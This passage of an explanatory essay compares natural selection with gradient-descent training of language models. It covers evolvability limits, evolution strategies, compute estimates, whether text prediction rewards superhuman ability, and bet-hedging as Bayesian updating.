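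In the model, only average fitness matters, so a lineage gets no information about which situation killed an ancestor or what the right response would have been. Learning theorists already had a model with a similar restriction, called the statistical query model. As *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) defines it, a learner never sees individual examples. It can only request the average value of some function of the situation and the correct response, and the answer may be wrong by up to a fixed tolerance. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) defines a narrower kind of query, the correlational query, in which the learner requests the average of φ(x)f(x) for a function φ of its choice, where x is the situation and f(x) is the correct response.

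Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the classes that can evolve in Valiant's model are exactly the classes that a learner can learn efficiently from correlational queries. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states the two directions as separate theorems. A learner can imitate evolution by querying the fitness of each mutant, because that fitness is the average of r(x)f(x), which is the answer to a correlational query. To show that evolution can imitate such a learner, Feldman constructed rules that carry a record of the answers so far, with mutations whose effect on fitness depends on the next answer. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* shows that the equivalence still holds if the ideal rule changes slowly.

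Parity functions are the standard example of functions that can't evolve in this model. Suppose an animal has 50 sensors, each reading +1 or −1 at random, and the best response is the product of the readings from some subset of them. There are 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, about 10¹⁵. Any two different parity functions agree in exactly half of all situations, so an animal that uses the wrong subset has a fitness of zero, even if it is wrong about only one sensor. Selection therefore can't favor subsets that are closer to the right one.

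Choosing queries more cleverly does not get around this. For any function φ with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parity functions add up to at most 1. If the tolerance is 0.001, each query can rule out at most a million of the 10¹⁵ possibilities, so a learner needs about a billion queries. With 100 sensors, it needs about 10²⁴. But a learner that sees individual examples can solve the problem with school algebra, because each example gives one equation about which sensors matter. With 50 sensors, slightly more than 50 examples are usually enough to solve for all the unknowns.

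*Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) describes Valiant's model as quite restricted. Feldman showed that even linear separators, rules that take a weighted vote of the facts, can't evolve to do noticeably better than chance if they have to work under every possible distribution of situations. Some of these limits come from how the model scores fitness. If responses can fall between yes and no and selection penalises the squared error, linear separators that leave a clear margin between the two answers can evolve. Even in the original model, a very simple rule such as "flee if there is a rustle and a smell" can evolve when all combinations of facts are equally common, because adding or dropping one condition changes fitness by a noticeable amount.

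Gradient descent has the same weakness if it uses only averages. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, studied networks that train on batches of m examples, with some random noise of size σ in each gradient. They proved that

error ≥ 1/2 − (J/σ) × (1/m + C)^(1/4).

J is the total distance that the gradients would push the weights if the labels were random, and C is the average squared correlation between two functions from the class. For parities on 100 sensors, C is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and its fourth root is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. If the network trains on the full average, so that 1/m is negligible, the error stays very close to 1/2, the same as guessing, for any reasonable J and σ. If m is 1, the bracket is about 1 and the bound rules nothing out.

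Abbe and Sandon also proved that gradient descent on one example at a time can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. But the network has to start from weights they designed to make training carry out that algorithm's steps. Developers start from random weights and use large batches, so neither theorem describes a real training run. With a batch of a million examples, the bound is 1/2 − 0.03 × J/σ, which is too weak to be of much use unless J/σ is small.

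Gradient descent on text has a more practical advantage over natural selection. Abbe and Sandon's negative result for full gradients applies to products of many sensor readings, but products of a small fixed number remain learnable. If a document works out the running product one sensor at a time, each step depends on only a few earlier tokens, and the log loss penalises an error at that step. Natural selection, by contrast, would penalise the final response, and only through its effect on offspring. People can also solve parity problems by algebra, although no such behaviour could evolve directly in Valiant's model, so the limits on outer optimisation don't carry over to the inner algorithm.

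### Evolution strategies on language models

Until recently, most researchers assumed that mutation could not train a network with billions of weights. An evolution strategy makes copies of a model, adds different random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scores the copies on a task. It then shifts the original's weights towards the noise in high-scoring copies and away from the noise in low-scoring ones. Unlike in natural selection, none of the copies survives.

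In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights using only 30 copies per round, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for much smaller networks. The task was Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points, against 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, with the same number of practice questions scored. They tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used one fixed set for the evolution strategy, so the comparison doesn't favour their method.

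Thirty random directions were enough to improve a model with 7 billion parameters, although the geometry above suggests they should be nearly useless. Dailey and colleagues calculate that such an update moves the model about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. They also found that later in training, all 30 copies often do worse than the original, yet the original keeps improving. Noise of the same size harms every copy by a similar amount, but copies that happen to move in the useful direction are harmed slightly less. Averaging N copies keeps the useful part of the movement and shrinks the rest by a factor of √N. Once the irrelevant movement is too small to do harm, adding copies brings no further gain, which happened at about 30.

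The results resemble a drift barrier. With less noise, some copies beat the original, but training went worse because the differences between copies were too small to distinguish from random variation in the scores.

The number of copies needed depends on the scoring and the model. Cho and Han (2026) point out in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that one random direction per update is enough for a smooth score like log loss, while right-or-wrong scoring has often needed about 30. They trace much of the difference to how the methods normalise scores. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion weights got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, 16 copies did almost as well as 64. The larger models would have needed more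 copies if the difficulty depended only on the number of weights.

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) suggests that pretraining contributes more to a model's abilities than the search that follows it. Gan and Isola added random noise to pretrained models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights and counted how often the result did better on a task. The proportion of improved variants grew with the size of the model. Picking the best 50 of up to 5,000 random variants and letting them vote roughly matched reinforcement learning on several benchmarks. In an experiment with small networks that continue curves, they found no useful variants near an untrained network, but some random variants of a network trained on many types of curve predicted a straight line well. They attribute part of the gain on language benchmarks to better formatting of answers.

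Later work has qualified this result. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports substantial gains from random perturbation, selection and voting without changing the weights, which suggests that the voting explains part of the earlier result. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the random search on 18 models and found lasting improvements at school mathematics in 12 of them. It also ran the search on nine other behaviours. Only a narrow range of weight changes could bring out three of these, and for those three the search found no lasting improvement in any model.

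All of these experiments start from weights that gradient descent had already found. Sarkar and colleagues tested the harder case of pretraining from scratch, using a six-layer network of 8-bit whole numbers and up to 1,048,576 mutants per update. It reached a log loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a transformer of similar size that trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. The largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer, and a population of two did far worse. Both losses are poor by current standards, and the networks had different designs, so the small lead means little. The result does show that mutation can optimise the prediction objective, though it takes a lot of compute even for a tiny model. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) gives a reason to expect the compute needed to rise with size, since the sampling variance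 of the update for a weight matrix grows in proportion to the number of weights in it.

### Counting the computation

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that re-running evolution would take about 10⁴¹ operations. She counted the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since neurons appeared, about a billion years ago, and assumed that the average animal was something like a tiny worm. Roughly 10²¹ animals alive at a time, each performing 10⁴ operations per second, gives 3 × 10⁴¹ operations over 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which agrees with her figure to within the precision of the inputs. The rate of 10⁴ operations per second is plausible for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 7,000 synapses, if each synapse accounts for about one operation per second.

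The estimate leaves out the possibly enormous amount of computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. It also assumes that a re-run would be as wasteful as the original, in which most of the animals were worms under no particular selection pressure for intelligence. Evolution may typically need more computation to produce intelligence than it did on Earth, since observers exist only where it succeeded. Cotra gave this estimate a weight of only 10% in her forecast.

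The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which was among the largest published estimates for any model. Evolution's total is 200 trillion times larger, and it would still be two trillion times larger than a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's. The advantage of slopes doesn't obviously close the gap. If each gradient step is worth 2.5 million blind trials, as on the straight slope above, the Grok 4 run would equal about 10³³ operations of blind search, still 80 million times too few. But the run used about 500 times as much computation as one human brain does from birth to adulthood, which Cotra puts at about 10²⁴ operations.

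### What gradient descent leaves to the developers

Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose shape is fixed. Developers choose the number of layers, how they connect, the size of the vocabulary, the learning rate and the text. Natural selection had to find the equivalents of all of these. It changed the number of neurons and the rules by which they connect and learn, along with eyes, hands and the length of childhood. A longer childhood gives the same learning rule more experience to learn from, and a hand that can hold a stone makes many skills worth learning. Midler and Pan Vazquez's networks, which evolved to learn faster, are a small-scale example of selection improving the learner.

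Mutation can make changes of this kind because it doesn't need a slope. The number of layers can't change by a fraction, so backpropagation can't determine whether to add one, but a search by trial can test the change. Sarkar and colleagues also trained their network of whole numbers, which was awkward for ordinary backpropagation. Some developers now use selection to choose settings that gradient descent doesn't adjust. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), several copies of a model train side by side with different settings, and the method replaces weak copies and mutates the settings during training. On a set of puzzles, 16 copies tried about 1.8 times as many settings as eight copies did and reached a higher accuracy.

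Sixteen copies are very few compared with a wild population, and most design choices still come from people, who try far fewer variants than evolution did. But people can work out why a design failed and change several parts at once to fix it, which blind mutation can't do except by luck. A text-trained model has no body for them to design, so whatever selection contributed through hands and senses has to reach the model through the writing of people who had them.

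## Whether either objective stops rewarding ability at some level

Even the strongest search process stops improving a system once the objective has nothing left to reward. Many people expect prediction to stop rewarding ability at about the human level, because language models learn from human writing. Natural selection doesn't depend on human text, but it favours an ability only while that ability helps reproduction more than it hinders it.

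### The argument for a human ceiling

The argument has four premises:

1. Pretraining rewards a model only for giving high probability to the text in its training data.
2. People produced that text using human abilities.
3. A model with the abilities of a text's author could predict the text as well as anything could.
4. Pretraining doesn't build abilities that it doesn't reward.

If all four hold, pretraining can't make a model more capable than the people it learned from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, makes a similar claim about fine-tuning on an expert's examples: the model "can, at best, become as good as the demonstrator". Examples show what the expert did, but not why it was good or what to do when the situation changes. The guide therefore argues for reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, because people can often judge an answer they couldn't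 have written.

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* (Nardo, 2022) responds to the broader claim that pretraining doesn't require a model to know things no human knows. On that view, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it doesn't appear on the internet, and a model can predict the internet without knowing it. The same would apply to proofs that no mathematician has found.

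### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting an author's text can require abilities the author lacks. He gives the example of a list in which each line holds the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The writer picks the primes and multiplies them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right reaches the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes.

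Suppose the primes have 300 digits each. There are about 10²⁹⁷ primes of that length, so a model that can't factor the product has a log loss of nearly 1,000 bits on the first prime. A model that could factor it would have almost no loss. The product determines the primes, so all of this loss is part of the prediction gap and none of it is irreducible randomness. No known program can factor such a number in a practical amount of time, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to do it either. The example shows only that the objective would reward an ability that the writer of the list didn't need.

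Another of his examples uses a hash function, which turns a text into a short code that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can write down a code followed by the text that produced it, but predicting the text from the code would require reversing the function.

Ordinary writing contains milder cases. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but a model has to predict the results from the description of the method. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* borrows a similar example from Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, in which doctors who don't understand a new disease write down what happens to their patients. One patient is a bat farmer who arrives with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors can record the fever without a theory of the disease, but predicting it reliably across many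 cases eventually requires one.

A model also has to predict people's mistakes. A person can misspell a word without knowing their own habits, but an observer has to know the person well to predict which word they will misspell. Yudkowsky compares the observer to an actress who plays a character's errors on purpose and is less error-prone than the character. He also notes that people spend hours or days writing some texts, while GPT-4 had to predict each token in what he guessed was about 200 sequential steps of computation.

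As with the missing test result in Majumdar's medical example, though, no ability recovers an outcome that depends on something the text leaves out.

### Text records more than its authors

Nardo questions the premise that human abilities produced the text. People typed it, but it also records things that they only observed or copied. If the internet contains many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, a model would lower its loss by learning to play like Stockfish. Nardo suggests thinking of the whole universe as the author of the internet, and of people as the parts of it that touch the keyboard.

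He counts a model as having learned chess if its weights contain something that works as a chess engine, or if a short program could play well by repeatedly prompting the model for the next move in a game between two Stockfish engines. He doesn't claim that any language model will manage this, since the network's design may prevent it, but he argues that the internet's human authorship doesn't rule it out.

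Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran something close to this test in 2024, when they trained a network of 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's estimates of the winning chances after possible moves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess without searching ahead. Stockfish was rated 3652 on a separate list in April 2026, but the two scales aren't comparable, so the gap doesn't measure how far the network falls short of Stockfish.

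Its skill also depended on familiar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) rates the same network at 2750 on standard chess but reports that it fell to nearly amateur level on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. Training on prediction with data from a superhuman source can therefore produce very strong play, at least on positions like those in the training data.

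### What an ideal predictor could do

Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor in the 1960s and later proved how well it works. Suppose a computer that can run any program is given a sequence of fair coin flips as its program. Let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the text x. After seeing x, the predictor gives each possible next symbol the probability that M assigns to it given x.

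Suppose that some real process generates text, with probability μ(x) of producing the text x, and that a program of L bits can imitate it, using further coin flips for anything random. The computer receives exactly those L bits with probability 2⁻ᴸ, and from then on it produces x with probability μ(x). Other programs can only add to the total, so

M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᴸ μ(x).

Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + L.

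The left side is the predictor's total log loss on the text, and the first term on the right is the loss of someone who knew the true process from the beginning. Not knowing the process adds at most L bits to the total, however long the text is. If a program of a billion bits could imitate everything that produces the internet, the extra loss would average at most 67 millionths of a bit per token over 15 trillion tokens, the amount of text Llama 3 trained on.

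The ideal predictor would also factor the products on Yudkowsky's list. A short program can write the list by choosing two primes, multiplying them and printing the product before the primes. Once the product is visible, only runs of the program that chose its prime factors remain possible. Human ability doesn't appear in the bound.

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the result for processes whose probabilities a computer can estimate. The result does not cover a coin whose chance of heads is a number that no program can compute. The extra loss on such a coin keeps growing, but slowly enough that the average per toss still goes to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the choice of computer changes the bound by only a constant, but the constant can be enormous if the computer needs a very long program for ordinary things.

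No program can compute M, because that would require knowing the output of every possible program, including those that never stop. Computable approximations exist, and with enough data the exact predictors built on different computers come to agree. But *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) points out that the approximations don't always come to agree, so one can't rely on both computability and agreement at once. Solomonoff's result shows that the prediction objective doesn't stop rewarding ability at the human level, but it doesn't show that a network of a given size, trained by gradient descent, will get past that level.

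### Whether the difficulty of the task matters

Yudkowsky also wrote that the task of GPT models is "harder than being an actual human". Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, accepted that the ability needed to predict the internet isn't capped at human level, but called the comparison wrong. He argued that human brains also work partly by minimising errors in predicting what the senses report, and that the ability this task can require isn't capped either. For example, a friend of his analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the discovery of the Higgs boson, and predicting those readings required modelling huge numbers of particle collisions and the detectors that recorded them. With unlimited resources, predicting everything the eyes could see would require understanding as much of the universe as predicting all text would.

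A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called it a type error to compare predicting text with being human, because the first is a task and the second is a level of performance. Tasks can be compared only after fixing a level of performance for each. The commenter thought that predicting the retina's signals well enough to live a normal life is easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but that this comparison is not very informative. People would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 does, and the commenter found it hard to say which task is harder at realistic levels.

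Kulveit thinks the important question is how systems with limited resources use them. Yudkowsky gives the example of a mind that assigns a 20% probability to "mongo" being the next nonsense word someone makes up. Its loss on that word would be 2.3 bits, compared with about 23 bits for guessing uniformly among all five-letter strings. Kulveit replies that this would take so much data and computation that a smart system of any realistic size wouldn't attempt it. People would also benefit from predicting lottery numbers, but we learn nothing about how people think from that.

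Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar point with a game. Suppose you play rock-paper-scissors and see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which in a sense is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random still wins a third of the time, and this takes no mathematical skill. The difficulty of perfect play therefore matters only if a system gets good enough to face it.

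Evidence from real models supports Christiano's caution. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) reports that language models already appeared to be much better than people at predicting the next word. At the time, they also made elementary reasoning errors that most adults wouldn't make. One reason, raised by a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, is that the loss counts every token equally, while people care about a small fraction of them, such as the answer to a question.

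Yudkowsky answered that he had been replying to the specific argument that a model won't learn abilities humans lack because imitating human text doesn't require them. He agreed that prediction isn't harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve. In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, another commenter said that prediction is harder than being human in the way that chess is, since someone who plays as well as a person can still improve, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this. His defenders say that the essay is about which way the incentive points for a model that already has roughly human abilities, and that the incentive still favours more ability. Kulveit accepts this, so the remaining dispute is about how much ability the incentive produces in a real system.

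### How large the incentive is

Nardo's chess example gives a way to estimate the incentive. Suppose a better understanding of chess lets a model raise the probability it assigns to an engine's actual move from 0.3 to 0.5. The loss on that token falls by log₂(0.5/0.3), or 0.74 bits. If such moves make up one token in 100,000, the average loss falls by about 7 millionths of a bit per token.

A tiny improvement on something common can lower the loss much more. If a type of token makes up 1% of all text and the model raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.51, the average loss falls by about 290 millionths of a bit, nearly 40 times as much as it does from the chess improvement. A network with limited capacity therefore gains more by using its weights for the common case, even though the chess improvement is far more impressive. Christiano's game adds a further problem, because partial progress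 doesn't lower the loss. Each encrypted move adds log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, to the loss of every player who can't break the code, including one who has learned a great deal about cryptography. Breaking the code would lower the loss, but gradient descent has no slope to follow towards it.

Chess and factoring are easier to learn in stages, because a list with small products rewards a model for finding small factors, and weak moves are easier to predict than strong ones. Developers can also change the mix of training data. If every token comes from a chess engine, the same improvement lowers the average loss by 0.74 bits. This helps explain why DeepMind's specialised network plays like a grandmaster while general language models still struggle at chess, as *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported in 2026.

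### Models that do better than their sources

A model can also outperform the people it learned from when none of its sources is superhuman. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks of 50 million weights to predict the moves in human games from Lichess, which had about a billion games available. One network saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The networks read the moves as text and never received the rules. The researchers had each network play 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths.

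The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a program picks from the model's possible tokens. At a temperature of 1 it follows the model's probabilities, and near zero it almost always picks the most likely token. At temperatures near zero, the networks that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, while the network that had learned from players rated up to 1500 played no better than those players. The researchers suggest that players rated 1000 resemble 1500 players who make random mistakes, but that 1500 players don't resemble 2000 players who make random mistakes.

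Lowering the temperature improves play because it acts as an implicit vote among the players. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and 20% choose each of three worse moves. A perfect predictor gives the moves these probabilities, so sampling from them finds the best move 40% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the best move to 57%, and a temperature near zero picks it almost every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that, if each player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a perfect predictor at a temperature of 1 can't outperform the best player in its training data, because its expected result is the average of the players' results.

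In this example, the prediction objective penalises the better play. A model that gave the best move a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01 would choose well, but its average loss on the players' moves would be about 4 bits, compared with 1.9 bits for the accurate probabilities. Pretraining rewarded the network for learning how often people find the best move, and lowering the temperature used that knowledge to strengthen its play. The gain was modest in most positions and much larger in a few. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from about 23% to 30%, and the average chance of winning by about 2 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues stress that their result shows errors being removed and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

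Voting fails when people share a mistake. If 60% of writers repeat the same misconception, a model sampled at low temperature will repeat it too. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines other ways for a model to surpass its sources, using a fictional world of people, places and facts. Simulated experts, each with some true beliefs and many false ones, wrote paragraphs about this world, and the researchers trained small language models on those paragraphs.

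When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When experts wrote mostly about subjects they knew, a model could reach nearly perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model did worse on questions that no single expert could answer, which required combining two facts known to different experts, such as where someone was born and who governs that place. It answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step.

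The vote and the division of labour produce answers that at least one expert already had. The combined facts were also in the data, although no expert held both. Abreu and colleagues note that their categories leave out "skill discovery", which means gaining an ability that none of the sources had. Answering the original claim about virus genomes and unproved theorems would require evidence of skill discovery.

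Users can also ask a predictor for better work than its typical source produces. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, titotal argued that a model trained only on human games would use its resources to predict how a champion plays and would lose badly to Stockfish, whose objective is to win. Tom Shlomi replied that some texts state the outcome before the events. If the training games list the winner first, a user can prompt the model with "White wins" to get White's moves.

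Suppose people play one move 10% of the time and win 80% of those games, and otherwise play another move and win 50%. They win 53% of games overall, and the better move appears in 0.08/0.53, or 15%, of those wins. Asking the model for a win therefore raises the probability of the better move from 10% to 15%, which still leaves the worse move much more likely. The model also predicts an opponent who is going to lose, and a real opponent may play better. Shlomi thinks a good enough predictor could still reach superhuman play this way, while titotal thinks the comparison with Stockfish shows that the objective uses computation inefficiently, even if it sets no absolute limit.

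### Where natural selection stops

Selection favours an ability only if its benefits to reproduction outweigh its harms. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses roughly 20% of its energy at rest, so a slightly better brain has to bring in enough food, safety or offspring to make up for the energy it uses. In 2013, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues measured this trade-off by breeding guppies for large or small brains. After two generations, brain size differed by about 9%, and the females with larger brains did better on a learning test involving numbers. But the fish with larger brains also had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

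A species can lose an ability that no longer benefits it. Some Mexican cavefish descend from sighted fish and have lost their eyes. Moran and colleagues estimated in 2015 that vision accounts for up to 15% of resting energy use in young surface fish of the same species. In a dark cave with little food, a fish that saves this energy is better off. The log loss, by contrast, doesn't penalize the computation a model uses. An ability that improves any prediction lowers the loss, and its only drawback is that it competes with other uses for the same weights, because developers fix the size of the network.

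Rivalry can raise the ability that selection favours. A squirrel that has stored enough nuts for the winter gains little from finding more, but a fox that catches most rabbits today will catch fewer as the rabbits become faster. A simple model shows the effect when members of a species compete with each other. Let a be an individual's ability and ā the population's average, and suppose that

fitness = 1 + 0.2(a − ā) − 0.05a².

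If nobody has any of the ability, a mutant with a = 1 has fitness 1.15 and spreads. Selection keeps favouring more ability until the average reaches 2, where the fitness gained from a little more ability equals the fitness lost by having it. A mutant with a = 3 would then have fitness 0.75, while everyone else has 0.8. The population has become much more able but, as in Gardner's example of selfishness, its mean fitness has fallen, from 1 to 0.8. Halving the fitness lost at each level of ability moves the stopping point from 2 to 4. On this model, an arms race can raise ability a long way, but not without limit. Energy that is easier to obtain, perhaps from better food, raises the limit.

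Arms races in nature also end. Rough-skinned newts in western North America carry tetrodotoxin, the poison found in pufferfish, and garter snakes there have evolved resistance to it. Hanifin and colleagues reported in 2008 that at roughly a third of the sites they studied, the snakes were so resistant that the local newts posed little danger to them. A newt at one of these sites would gain little from being more toxic unless the increase was very large. Resistance also has a drawback, since more resistant snakes tend to crawl more slowly.

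Natural selection may have kept rewarding intelligence for an especially long time because people were competing with other people. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that primates need their intelligence mainly for dealing with each other, and a clever group makes cleverness more valuable to each member. It is hard to test how much of human intelligence this explains. Selection among people also has no fixed direction. Kong and colleagues (2017) found that Icelanders with more of the genetic variants associated with longer schooling had fewer children on average, and that the variants were slowly becoming rarer. Years of schooling are a poor measure of ability, but the finding shows that selection can work against a trait that an economy rewards.

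### What "less powerful in the limit" can mean

A perfect predictor of all text would have abilities far beyond any person's, and so would an organism with the highest fitness its environment allows. Such an organism might control every resource on the planet. Christiano thinks nearly perfect fitness is probably harder to achieve than nearly perfect log loss. The entropy of the text sets a fixed floor for log loss, so a predictor can gain only a finite amount of reward by improving. Fitness depends on rivals, so a level of ability that wins today may lose after the rivals improve.

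The question can also be whether either objective stops rewarding ability at the human level. In prediction, more ability never raises the lowest loss a model can reach, and it lowers that loss wherever the text depends on something the model can't yet work out. The reduction may be tiny, and it is zero for abilities that don't affect text. Selection can favour abilities that nobody writes about, such as the balance and touch needed to climb a tree, but it can also favour less ability, as it did in cavefish that lost their eyes. Selection could still favour less ability with unlimited time and an unlimited population, because an ability's drawbacks, such as the energy it uses, are part of fitness.

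A high ceiling on the ability an objective rewards gives little guidance about the level a process reaches in practice. Gradient descent can stop far below the ceiling where partial progress doesn't reduce the loss, as with the encrypted game, or where using the network's capacity for something else reduces it more. Selection can stop where every small change makes an animal worse, as with the backwards retina. Human intelligence reflects what ancestral conditions favored and which mutations happened to occur, so it doesn't show the most that selection could produce. Similarly, the level a text predictor reaches depends on which abilities reduce the loss enough to justify the weights they occupy.

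## When the two objectives agree and when they diverge

Prediction and natural selection reward exactly the same thing when a lineage's growth depends only on how well its members match a changing environment that they all share. Few real organisms live under those conditions, but the case helps show where the two objectives diverge and which abilities each then favours.

### Selection as Bayesian updating

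Bayes's rule gives the correct way to revise the probability of a hypothesis after seeing new evidence:

new probability = old probability × the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence ÷ the average probability that all the hypotheses gave to it.

Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's old probability by the probability it gave the data, then divides by the average of that probability across all hypotheses, weighted by their old probabilities. The rule for a variant's share of a population has the same form. The new share is the old share times the variant's fitness, divided by the population's mean fitness. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matched the two rules term by term, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently reached the same result.

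Suppose a population has equal numbers of two types of plant. The first type leaves offspring in proportion to 0.8 in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry year, and the second in proportion to 0.5 every year. After ten years, eight of them wet, the first type outnumbers the second by 0.8⁸ × 0.2² to 0.5¹⁰, or about 6.9 to 1. Now suppose one weather forecaster always gives an 80% chance of rain and another always gives 50%. A statistician who starts with even odds between them would reach the same 6.9 to 1 after the same ten years. The first forecaster's total log loss is 7.2 bits and the second's is 10, and 2 to the power of the difference is 6.9, so under these conditions selection favors the type whose matching forecaster has the lower log loss.

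Shalizi also proved, under some technical conditions, that Bayes's rule shifts probability towards the hypotheses with the smallest prediction gap per observation, even if every hypothesis is wrong. Applied to selection, the theorem implies that the population shifts towards the types whose implicit forecasts are closest to the truth.

Harper points out that Bayes's rule is a special case of the rule for selection, because a type's fitness can depend on the rest of the population, as in Gardner's example of selfishness. The probability that a forecaster gave to rain doesn't depend on how many people believe the forecaster. Bayes's rule also can't introduce a hypothesis that nobody had considered, while mutation keeps introducing new variants. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, objects that the match between the two rules holds only for selection without mutation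 in an infinite population, and prefers to treat each mutation as a small experiment with the parent as the control. According to *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024), the match can extend to mutation if we compare evolution to tracking a hidden quantity that changes between observations. Mutation then corresponds to the step in which the tracker allows for the change.

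Any quantities that grow in proportion to their size and are then rescaled to add up to one follow the same equation, so the algebra doesn't show that a population forecasts anything. The match matters for the comparison with prediction only if fitness is proportional to a probability, and biologists have found a situation in which it is.

### Growth in a changing environment

In 1956 John Kelly worked out how a gambler who reinvests all winnings should divide the money among the horses in a race. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* describes how biologists later applied the result to organisms that face unpredictable conditions. Desert annuals are the standard example. Because a seed that germinates in a drought year dies without reproducing, many of these plants produce seeds that germinate in different years, which biologists call bet-hedging.

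Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, analyse a lineage in which each individual develops into one of several types, and only the type that matches the year's conditions survives. Write p(e) for the probability of condition e, x(e) for the fraction of the lineage that develops into the matching type, and d(e) for the number of offspring that each survivor leaves. In a year with condition e, the lineage multiplies by d(e)x(e). Its long-run growth in bits per generation is the average of the logarithm of this factor:

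growth = Σ p(e) log₂ d(e) − H − Σ p(e) log₂ [p(e) / x(e)].

H is the entropy of the conditions, and the last term is the prediction gap, with the lineage's proportions x in place of a model's probabilities q. If the lineage can't change the payoffs d(e), it grows fastest when its proportions equal the true probabilities, which makes the prediction gap zero.

Suppose that 80% of years are wet and 20% are dry, and that each survivor leaves two offspring. The first term is 1 bit and the entropy is 0.722 bits. A lineage with 80% of its members prepared for a wet year has no prediction gap, so it grows at 0.278 bits per generation. Over a hundred years, of which 80 are wet, it becomes about 235 million times larger. A lineage that splits its members evenly has a prediction gap of 0.278 bits and doesn't grow.

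A lineage that prepares every member for a wet year has the highest average number of offspring, 1.6 per member compared with 1.36 for the 80–20 split, but it dies out in the first dry year. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, simulated a similar choice between nesting in a valley, which is safe in sun, and nesting on a plateau, which is safe in rain. The chance of sun was 75%, and a safe nest produced three offspring. A population that always chose the valley grew from 10 individuals to 15.9 million in 13 generations, and the first rain killed all of them. The population that chose the valley 75% of the time reached 174 million after 25 generations, far more than any other surviving population.

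A warning sign helps such a lineage as much as it helps a predictor. If the plants could tell in advance whether the year would be wet, their growth would rise from 0.278 bits to 1 bit, a gain equal to the entropy of the weather. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove that an imperfect sign increases growth by the number of bits by which it reduces uncertainty about the weather, provided the lineage can match its proportions to the probabilities with and without the sign. A language model gets the same gain in log loss from an informative earlier sentence.

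Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, propose defining fitness in general as an environment's payoff multiplied by the probability that a type in effect assigns to that environment. They conclude that selection maximises a population's information about its surroundings, and call this the governing principle of natural selection. They work with selection acting alone on asexual organisms, where the match with Bayes's rule is exact.

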